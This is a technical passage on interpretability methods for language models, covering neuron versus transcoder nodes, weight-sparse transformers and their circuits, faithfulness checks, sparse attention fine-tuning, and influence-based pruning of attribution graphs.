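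### Why the comparisons disagree

The results from Anthropic and from Arora and colleagues are compatible because they compare different things. Arora and colleagues matched neurons against SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection, and did not include a CLT in the benchmark. They tested whether a circuit could select the right verb form in templated sentences, while Anthropic measured reconstruction, automated interpretability and graph scores on varied text. Setting the other neurons to their average values over templated sentences preserves much of what those sentences share, so the circuit mainly has to account for the difference between singular and plural, which makes a small circuit easier to find.

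The studies also treat neurons outside the circuit differently. Anthropic deleted neurons with low activations, although a weakly active neuron can still have a large effect. Arora and colleagues kept the neurons that most affected the output. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran the simplest control, which is to use the same tracing method on ordinary neurons instead of CLT features.

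Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, help explain Anthropic's result. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, which reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than always predicting the average would. They then trained a single linear map per layer to correct the output. With this correction, the model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. Much of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's output, and a comparison based on reconstruction error will make neurons look less useful than they are.

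Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons. They searched 13 public transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary but typically accounted for about half of feature activity in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of attribution-graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. They were much less common in early layers.

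The other features are less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in the second transcoder, and for most dictionary sizes more than half of the recurring features were near-copies of neurons. The researchers also compared how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder and the neuron-like features alone each scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. A sensible label for one of those other features could therefore tell a reader more about the dictionary than about the model.

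Learned features do have advantages over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, testing 1,500 of them. The best transcoder feature was most active on the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each were active, and transcoder features isolated the colour by combining neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but harder across their full range of activation. This comparison of interpretability comes from automated tests, so it does not show which graphs people would read more accurately.

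For now, the evidence supports using neurons as nodes in late layers, where transcoders often copy them, and learned features in early layers or for specific phrases. There is less evidence on CLTs, since Shabalin and Piotrowski studied mostly per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two small CLTs, they found that features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not match the original computation, which would make the shorter paths harder to trust.

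Neither kind of node solves the problem of having too many connections. Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons for subject–verb agreement and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of connections by training models whose weights are mostly zero.

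## Sparse connections: models trained to have small circuits

A model can have few active features and still have many connections between them. Suppose ten features are active on a prompt. Influence in a language model runs only forwards, so there can be at most 45 links between them, one for each pair, which is a lot to keep track of. If the model has only twelve links, the reader has the same ten labels to learn but can check every interaction.

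Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity in a post titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to most others. Weight sparsity means that most of a model's weights are zero. It is a direct way to get circuit sparsity because a zero weight passes nothing on. Ordinary models are dense, with nearly all their weights non-zero.

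### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. The models resemble GPT-2, but in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

At every training step, a standard optimiser updates all the weights. The training program then keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so they can return if their next update is large enough. The model starts dense and usually reaches its final sparsity halfway through training. Gao and colleagues also made the activations mildly sparse, with about a quarter of them non-zero.

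This method lets a model become wider without gaining any non-zero weights. For example, if a matrix connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons and 10,000 of its million weights are non-zero, each neuron has ten connections on average. If the matrix doubles in both directions and keeps 10,000 non-zero weights, the average falls to five. The wider model can divide its concepts among more neurons, and each neuron is easier to trace.

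The models have one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow the current one. Its meaning is obvious, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a string or a set. In a third, the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested.

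For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

The search gives each node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it does not. A node outside the circuit always has its average activation over the training data, $\bar{x}_i$, in place of its real activation $x_i$:

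$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad L = L_{task} + \beta \sum_i m_i$$

Here $L_{task}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct continuation. The second term of $L$ penalises every node that stays, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A switch has no useful gradient because it jumps between 0 and 1, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. The same switches apply to every prompt and token position, so the resulting circuit describes the whole task, unlike an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt.

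Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had a similar training loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges on average than the dense model's. Part of this gap may come from how they count edges. In a dense model, almost any two retained nodes that could be connected are connected, so the same number of nodes gives more edges.

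Sparse models still tend to have smaller circuits than dense models when size is measured in nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison this way on three English-language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Dense models can also have circuits with few nodes, as Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement.

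### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for matching quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, counting each place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model reads an opening bracket and quotation mark as a single token, either `("` or `('`, and later has to produce `")` or `')`. It does this in four steps:

1. The embedding of the opening token sets one residual channel for a double quotation mark and another for a single one.
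2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is a quote detector, which writes a positive value for either kind of mark. The other is a quote classifier, which writes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector to decide where to attend. The final token sends out the same positive query whatever the text is, so the head attends strongly to the opening mark and largely ignores the words in between. It then copies the quote classifier's value from there to the final position.
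4. A positive value raises the probability of `")`, and a negative value raises that of `')`.

Unlike an attribution graph, this account also covers attention, so the reader can see what caused the head to attend to the mark.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The remaining 32 could matter for other text. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes against the training data and found that only some have exactly one meaning there.

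Harder tasks gave less tidy circuits. The simplified account of bracket counting uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the model. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each.

### Whether the circuit matches the model

The search shows that a circuit can perform the task when all other nodes are fixed at their averages. Gao and colleagues also tested the reverse, fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Performance on the task fell severely, although the circuit was a tiny fraction of the model, so the remaining nodes could not do the task without it. The circuit could still work differently inside the full model than on its own.

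Drori found several cases where this happened. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". A circuit for this contained an attention head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, but in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. In a circuit for recognising questions, one node distinguished questions from other sentences, but its activity on the last token did not do so in the full model. A reader who labelled the head or the node from its behaviour in the circuit would misdescribe the full model.

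The search can even produce circuits for behaviour that makes no sense. Drori replaced the correct pronouns with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task took about 10 nodes. A low loss and a small circuit are therefore some evidence of a real mechanism, but not enough to establish one.

A final test used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Drori repeated the search 100 times from different starting points, and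 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

One cause may be normalisation. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the last normalisation step then scales up what is left. A few nodes that each push weakly towards the right answer can then produce a confident prediction, even if the full model needed many more. Holding the normalisation at its original values made the circuits much larger, and performance on same-gender sentences improved in one model but worsened in another.

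These results do not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average values because this gave smaller circuits. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is useful.

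Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their bracket-counting circuit because they used it to predict mistakes by the full model. One attention head in the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another responds when the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Adding more items to a nested list should therefore dilute the signal until the model closes the list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake as the signal weakened. It also closed lists with too many brackets when a code comment contained an unmatched bracket, as the circuit implied.

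### What sparse training costs

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists instability and scalability as the main limitation of weight-sparse training.

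Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, even though most of their multiplications are by zero. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and on Nvidia's H100 the hardware for this is about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose hardware. Sparse models can't make good use of this faster hardware because their non-zero weights are scattered irregularly through each matrix. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that they can never use hardware as efficiently as dense ones, since routing each weight separately takes extra space on a chip.

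### Interpreting single weights

A circuit explains what its weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe what single MLP weights do across a model's whole range of training text. They set weights to zero one at a time and found the places in the text where this most changed the model's predictions. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when each weight matters. For example, a rule might apply when the current token is "import" or "from".

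Two checks determine whether a rule is good enough. The first, recovery, removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measures how much of the damage this prevents. The second, inverse, removes the weight everywhere except where the rule does not apply:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

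$CE_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $CE_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies, and $CE_{\neg f}$ is the loss with the weight kept only where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If keeping it only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.341, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply gives 2.349, inverse is 0.1.

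A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75 and inverse is at most 0.25. The rule must also apply to at most half of the tokens, because a rule that applies to nearly all tokens would prevent most of the damage without explaining anything.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori. Their controls were Pythia-70M and a dense model with the same architecture and training text as Drori's sparse model. They scored each rule on the text used to write it, on new text, and on ten further samples. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts only weights whose average score over those ten samples reliably clears the threshold.

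| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All these figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two Drori models give the fairest comparison, since the others differ in their training text as well as their sparsity. Of those two, the sparse model had a robust rate more than six times as high as the other's. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the robust rates support only about 10 to 15%. Using a different language model to write the rules changed some rates by as much as 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

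Most weights in a sparse model are zero and therefore need no explanation, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out, but about 85 to 90% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that the method cannot express, because its rules consider only nearby tokens. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

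A neuron's weights can reveal details that its label omits. One neuron in the OpenAI model seemed to detect numbers, but the rules for its nine non-zero input weights showed that different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Making existing models sparser

Training a sparse model from scratch takes so much compute that researchers have also looked for ways to get sparse connections from a dense model. One possibility is a sparsely connected CLT, which is trained with a mask that removes most of the virtual weights. Any two features are then either connected on every prompt or never connected.

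In a preliminary experiment on the six-layer Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of connections rose. In the run with the most detailed results, a feature typically had about 100 connections, though one for capitalised words after "of" had 169. Many of the features and connections seemed to make sense, but 100 inputs are too many to consider at once, and the clearest benefits would probably require fewer than 20.

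Reconstruction was poor throughout, partly because many features stopped activating. Memory is also an obstacle, because a mask between two dictionaries of a million features each has a trillion entries, and there is a mask for every pair of dictionaries. Features can also be too specific. If a later feature depends on animals in general, it may need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards and cats. The method takes its attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

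Attention was the focus of Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, who fine-tuned existing models to use fewer attention connections. They gave every connection between two token positions a gate that is either open or closed. Training then reduced the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a limit:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau$$

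Here $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\tau$ is the limit on the loss. Training pushes harder to close gates while the loss is below the limit, and prioritizes recovering performance once the loss rises above it. The researchers therefore do not have to choose the number of connections in advance.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections used |
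|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion weights) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, and OLMo largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks. The sparse models also had smaller circuits, with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges across all the tasks. On a task that involved copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original.

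Draye and colleagues also trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and examined ten attribution graphs to find which parts of attention were responsible for each edge between features. In the sparse model, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads. The analysis took minutes per graph instead of hours.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer, "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the dense model. The researchers could also trace what made those five heads attend from the end of the prompt to features related to "opposite" and "large". Ordinary attribution graphs lack this part of the explanation.

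However, these circuits belong to the fine-tuned model. The original may work differently despite having a similar loss, because the method was designed to make the model reorganise its attention. Someone who intends to use the sparse model can study it directly, but understanding the original requires further evidence that the two have similar mechanisms. The method also leaves the MLP weights dense.

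### Bridges and frontier models

Leogao's 2025 post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* announced the OpenAI work. In a comment on the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which must involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A readable circuit for quotation marks in a small model may reveal little about the most capable models.

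Gao and colleagues accept that their method cannot train a frontier model or fully explain one. They first reply that models of different sizes may use similar building blocks. They would like to train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and use the patterns they find to decide what to look for in other models.

Evidence for this idea is limited. Sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models that differ only in their random starting values, but different mechanisms could produce this similarity. The long-list mistake is more informative because the researchers predicted it from a sparse circuit and then found it in dense models of similar ability. Even so, a dense model might fail on long lists for another reason.

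Gao and colleagues' second reply is to connect a sparse model to a dense one with bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, an encoder converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts it back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together to convert accurately in both directions, and to match the dense model's final probabilities on mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ possible mixtures, so they trained only on runs that crossed between the models once.

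A bridge makes it possible to test a channel from the sparse model inside the dense one. Let $a$ be the channel's activation on the current prompt and $a'$ its activation on a contrasting prompt. The edit to the dense model is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\,r$$

where $r$ is the part of the bridge that belongs to this channel, adjusted for the difference in scale between the models, and $s$ is a strength from 0 to 1.

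They tried this on a dense model with four layers. In the first test, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and edited its activations using the sparse model's quote classifier. The probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the model had to put a new line after "return True" but a colon after "while True". Editing a channel that helps distinguish these cases made a colon more likely after "return True", though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

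The researchers therefore used the bridges to find directions in the dense model that affect its output in the expected way. They picked both channels by hand and did not show that the dense model uses the same sequence of steps as the sparse circuit. An edit could also change the answer through a mechanism that the dense model does not normally use. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

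Gao and colleagues suggest applying bridges to a frontier model in a narrow but important set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take fewer resources than explaining everything the model does, but the circuits might still be very large. They expect that interpreting complex behaviour in capable models would require automated tools, and they say some of it may have no simple description.

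## Pruning a graph by influence on the output

Pruning an attribution graph deletes nodes and edges from the description of the model but, unlike sparse training, leaves the model unchanged. Large cuts are possible because most of the features active on a prompt have little effect on the output that a researcher wants to explain. A feature's importance also depends on its indirect effects. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas features affect "Austin" partly through the Texas features, so a method that considered only direct edges would underestimate the influence of the Dallas features.

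### Calculating influence

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence, which takes account of every path from a node to the output. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for all the edges into the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

$A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$. If a feature has two inputs, +3 and −1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, so a path with shares of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2.

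The matrix $A$ holds the strengths of all paths with one edge. The entries of $A^2$ add up all paths with two edges between each pair of nodes, those of $A^3$ all paths with three, and so on. The influence matrix $B$ is the total:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series is finite because edges run only forwards, so every path ends. Multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$, which gives the shorter form on the right. We can therefore compute the total over all paths with a single matrix inversion instead of listing them.

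Each row of $B$ belongs to one target. A graph can have several output nodes $o$, so the method averages their rows, weighting each by the probability $p_o$ that the model gives to that token:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_{o} p_o\, B_{os}$$

The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the probabilities in the wrong order. As written, it would give every node an influence of zero, because output nodes have no outgoing edges. The paper's text describes the calculation correctly.

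*DifFRACT* applies the same matrix to image generators, with a chosen feature as the target instead of the next token. Its graphs typically have about 1,000 nodes and 100,000 edges before pruning, even after merging the copies of each feature at different positions.

### Cutting nodes, then edges

The node cut sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down for as long as their combined influence stays within a set share of the total for all nodes. This share, called the pruning threshold, is 0.8 by default.

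The edge cut works on the graph that remains. It recalculates the shares and the influences, then scores each edge:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = A_{ts} \times \text{influence}(t)$$

An edge therefore scores highly only if it supplies much of its target's input and the target strongly influences the output. For edges into an output node, the score uses the token's probability instead of the target's influence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

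Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs to a manageable size, and they call the choice arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues let users of the circuit-tracer library set the thresholds, and give an example with 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. The order of the two steps also varies. *SCAN* (2026), which describes a method for editing the knowledge in language models, cuts edges first and then removes any node that no longer influences another.

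With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, although the figures depend on prompt length. Edges fall faster partly because a tenth of the nodes can form only about a hundredth of the pairs. To reach a factor of 500, the edge cut must then remove roughly four-fifths of the remaining edges, and the removed edges account for only 2% of the total score. For the Dallas prompt, these ratios would reduce the estimated 2,350 feature nodes and 1.4 million edges to about 235 nodes and 2,800 edges.

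Actual graphs vary widely in size. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* examines 99 graphs from Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can trace circuits without writing code. The graphs have between 24 and 433 nodes and between 82 and 31,265 edges.

Computing the full graph for a long prompt is wasteful because most of it will be discarded. Ameisen and colleagues can instead build the graph outwards from the output. At each step, they estimate which unexplored nodes have the most influence, compute the inputs to those nodes and update the estimates. They treat unexplored nodes as error nodes, which have no known inputs, and stop after exploring a set number of nodes.

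### A worked example

Suppose an output $y$ takes 0.6 of its input from feature $f_1$, 0.3 from $f_2$ and 0.1 from $f_3$. The prompt has two tokens, $e_1$ and $e_2$. Feature $f_1$ takes all its input from $e_1$, $f_2$ takes half from each token, and $f_3$ takes all its input from $e_2$.

Each feature has a single path to the output, so its influence is its share of the output's input. The tokens influence the output only through the features, so a token's influence is the sum of the strengths of its paths. For $e_1$, the path through $f_1$ has a strength of 1 × 0.6 and the path through $f_2$ has a strength of 0.5 × 0.3, so its total influence is 0.75. For $e_2$, the total is 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.25.

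| Node | Influence | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.75 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $f_1$ | 0.60 | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| $f_2$ | 0.30 | 15.0% | 82.5% |
| $e_2$ | 0.25 | 12.5% | 95.0% |
| $f_3$ | 0.10 | 5.0% | 100.0% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the pseudocode keeps $e_1$ and $f_1$ but not $f_2$, because adding $f_2$ would take the running total to 82.5%, over the limit. With a threshold of 0.9, it also keeps $f_2$.

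The influences add up to 2, not 1, because influence that starts at a token counts once there and again at each feature it passes through. A threshold of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the remaining nodes explain 80% of the output. Here, the only feature left supplies 60% of the output's input. Long chains also take up more of the 0.8 than short ones, because the algorithm counts a signal five times if five features in a row pass it on.

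The edge cut removes nothing in this example. At a node threshold of 0.9, the four remaining edges have scores of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the algorithm must keep all four to reach 98%. When it recalculates the shares, however, it attributes all of $f_2$'s input to $e_1$, because $e_2$ is no longer in the graph.

Implementations may treat the node at the boundary differently. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a download page for circuit-tracer, describes the node cut as keeping nodes with cumulative influence "greater than or equal to" the threshold. If this means adding nodes until the total reaches the default threshold of 0.8, $f_2$ would be kept. The reader would then see two features instead of one in this example, though one node hardly matters in a graph with hundreds.

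Tokens may be another difference. The pseudocode ranks them alongside the features, so it deletes $e_2$ at both 0.8 and 0.9, even though a quarter of the output's input traces back to that token. It would also delete the output nodes first, because they have no influence by this definition, so any working program has to protect them. The download page does not mention a similar exception for tokens. Protecting $e_2$ would not help much at 0.8, because $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both gone and it would have nothing to connect to. A missing or isolated token is therefore not evidence that the token had no effect.

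### Effects that cancel out

Because influence is computed from absolute values, it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. Suppose an output receives +5 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from a third. The two large effects cancel, leaving a total input of +1, yet each has a 45% share of the influence, while the third feature has 9%. A pruning threshold of 0.95 would keep the two features that cancel and delete the third, whose effect equals the total. At 0.8, only one of the large features fits, so a reader would see a strong push in one direction and nothing opposing it.

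The ranking is still reasonable for predicting the effect of removing a single feature. Removing either large feature would change the output's input by 5, and removing the small one would change it by 1. But the ranking can mislead readers who take high influence to mean that a feature helps explain why the output was high.

Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. In this example, the positive features would then have shares of 83% and 17%, and the negative one would have no influence. The graph would be simpler but would hide inhibition, which can be an essential part of a mechanism. With absolute values, the inhibiting feature might stay in the graph, where its edge has a negative sign.

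### Testing influence against ablations

Influence is calculated from the local replacement model, so a node could rank highly without mattering much in the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and ablated every feature in turn, removing its contribution from the original model's activity, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge from the feature to the output. The feature's activation was the weakest predictor of the three, since a feature can be very active without having much to do with the answer.

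They also tested whether influence predicts how features affect one another. They ablated each feature over a range of three layers, starting from its own, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed relative to its original value. Across the 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and ablation effect, which equals 1 when the two rankings match perfectly, averaged 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

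This is good evidence that influence is useful for choosing which nodes to examine, although it probably overstates how well the graph matches the model. As in the Dallas interventions, the direct effects of one feature on another are almost bound to agree with the graph, so effects that pass through other features are a better test. Perturbing the local replacement model and the original in the same way produced similar changes one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Influence is therefore less certain along long paths than along short ones.

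The ablations also removed one feature at a time, while pruning discards about nine-tenths of the nodes at once. If two features can substitute for each other, ablating either one may have little effect, so single-feature ablations would not show that at least one of them is necessary.

### Pruning to preserve the output

Older pruning methods measure how much of the model they can remove before the output changes. They usually work on a set of prompts instead of one, and pair each prompt with a corrupted version, for example one with the names swapped. To remove a connection, they replace what it normally carries with what it carries on the corrupted prompt.

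ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs. It removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Every test needs another run of the model, so the search is slow. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), ACDC cannot handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters.

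Edge attribution patching avoids the repeated runs by estimating the effect of all removals at once from gradients:

$$\big| L(x \mid e_{ablated}) - L(x) \big| \approx \left| (e_{clean} - e_{ablated})^{T}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}} \right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss on prompt $x$, $e_{clean}$ is the value the connection normally carries, and $e_{ablated}$ is the value that replaces it. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two values, an assumption that is often inaccurate. It also scores each connection as if all the others were still in place.

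Edge Pruning, the method in the 2024 paper, deals with this second problem by learning which connections to keep. It gives each connection a mask and trains all the masks together, with a penalty on the number of connections kept, so the value of a connection depends on which others remain. Each component's inputs must be selected separately, so the method keeps a list of all earlier outputs in place of their running total in the residual stream. Edge Pruning recovered the known circuits of small models compiled from programs, and it has also been applied to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used a similar search on weight-sparse models, but with masks on nodes instead of connections.

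*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two gradient-based approaches. It ranks all connections by attribution patching, keeps the highest-scoring ones and runs Edge Pruning only on those. The paper reports that this is 46% faster than baseline algorithms without making the circuits less faithful. However, the quick estimate may discard an important connection, which the slower stage cannot recover.

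Coarse components limit how much these circuits can explain, because a circuit may include a whole MLP when only a few of its neurons matter. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that trains masks at several levels, from whole blocks down to single neurons, in one run. The method can remove a block entirely or keep the block and remove most of its neurons. It identifies the important parts but not their connections, so a reader still has to find out how the parts interact.

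The methods that learn masks all optimise them to preserve the model's output, while Anthropic's algorithm never checks whether the remaining nodes could produce it. Optimising for the output can favour a circuit that takes a shortcut the full model does not use, as Drori found with pronouns. Anthropic's algorithm cannot introduce such a shortcut because it only ranks paths that already exist in the local replacement model.

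### Choosing a fixed number of features

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, set the number of nodes in advance. They use a language model to write a description of each feature, so every extra feature adds to the cost. Their method, feature attribution patching (FAP), adapts the gradient estimate to CLT features:

$$S(f, t) = \sum_{s} \left( \Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)} \right)^{T} \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L}$$

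$\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in feature $f$'s activation at token position $t$ between the normal and corrupted prompts. $W_f^{(s)}$ is what the feature writes to a later place $s$ in the model, and the gradient estimates how much a change there would affect the chosen performance measure $\mathcal{L}$. FAP sums the effects over all the places a feature writes to and keeps the $K$ largest absolute scores on each prompt.

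A variant called FAP-Synergy looks for features that matter mainly in combination. It measures how much performance two features restore together and subtracts what each restores alone. If two features each restore 2% and together restore 20%, their synergy is 16 percentage points. Testing every pair would take too long, so the method considers only features near the cutoff and pairs each with eight features already safely in the circuit. Synergy can lift a feature over the cutoff but never counts against it.

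Chen and colleagues tested both versions on indirect object identification, a standard task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The table shows the KL divergence between the original Llama-3.2-1B and a replacement model restricted to the selected features. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are, so lower is better.

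| How features are chosen | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Patching features directly | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| RelP, adapted to CLTs | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |

Ranking features by activation worked worst, as it did in Anthropic's ablation tests. Direct patching worked well with 50 features but hardly improved with more. Chen and colleagues link this to how little a CLT reacts to changes in a single feature, which makes it hard to rank features by testing them separately.

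Synergy helped most when the number of features was small. Chen and colleagues conclude that 50 features chosen with synergy are as good as 75 chosen by the baselines, which would cut the work of interpretation by a third. The table makes this plausible, since the midpoint between plain FAP's scores at 50 and 100 features is 1.23. The reduction could differ in practice because the limit applies to each prompt separately, while the work depends on how many different features appear across all prompts.

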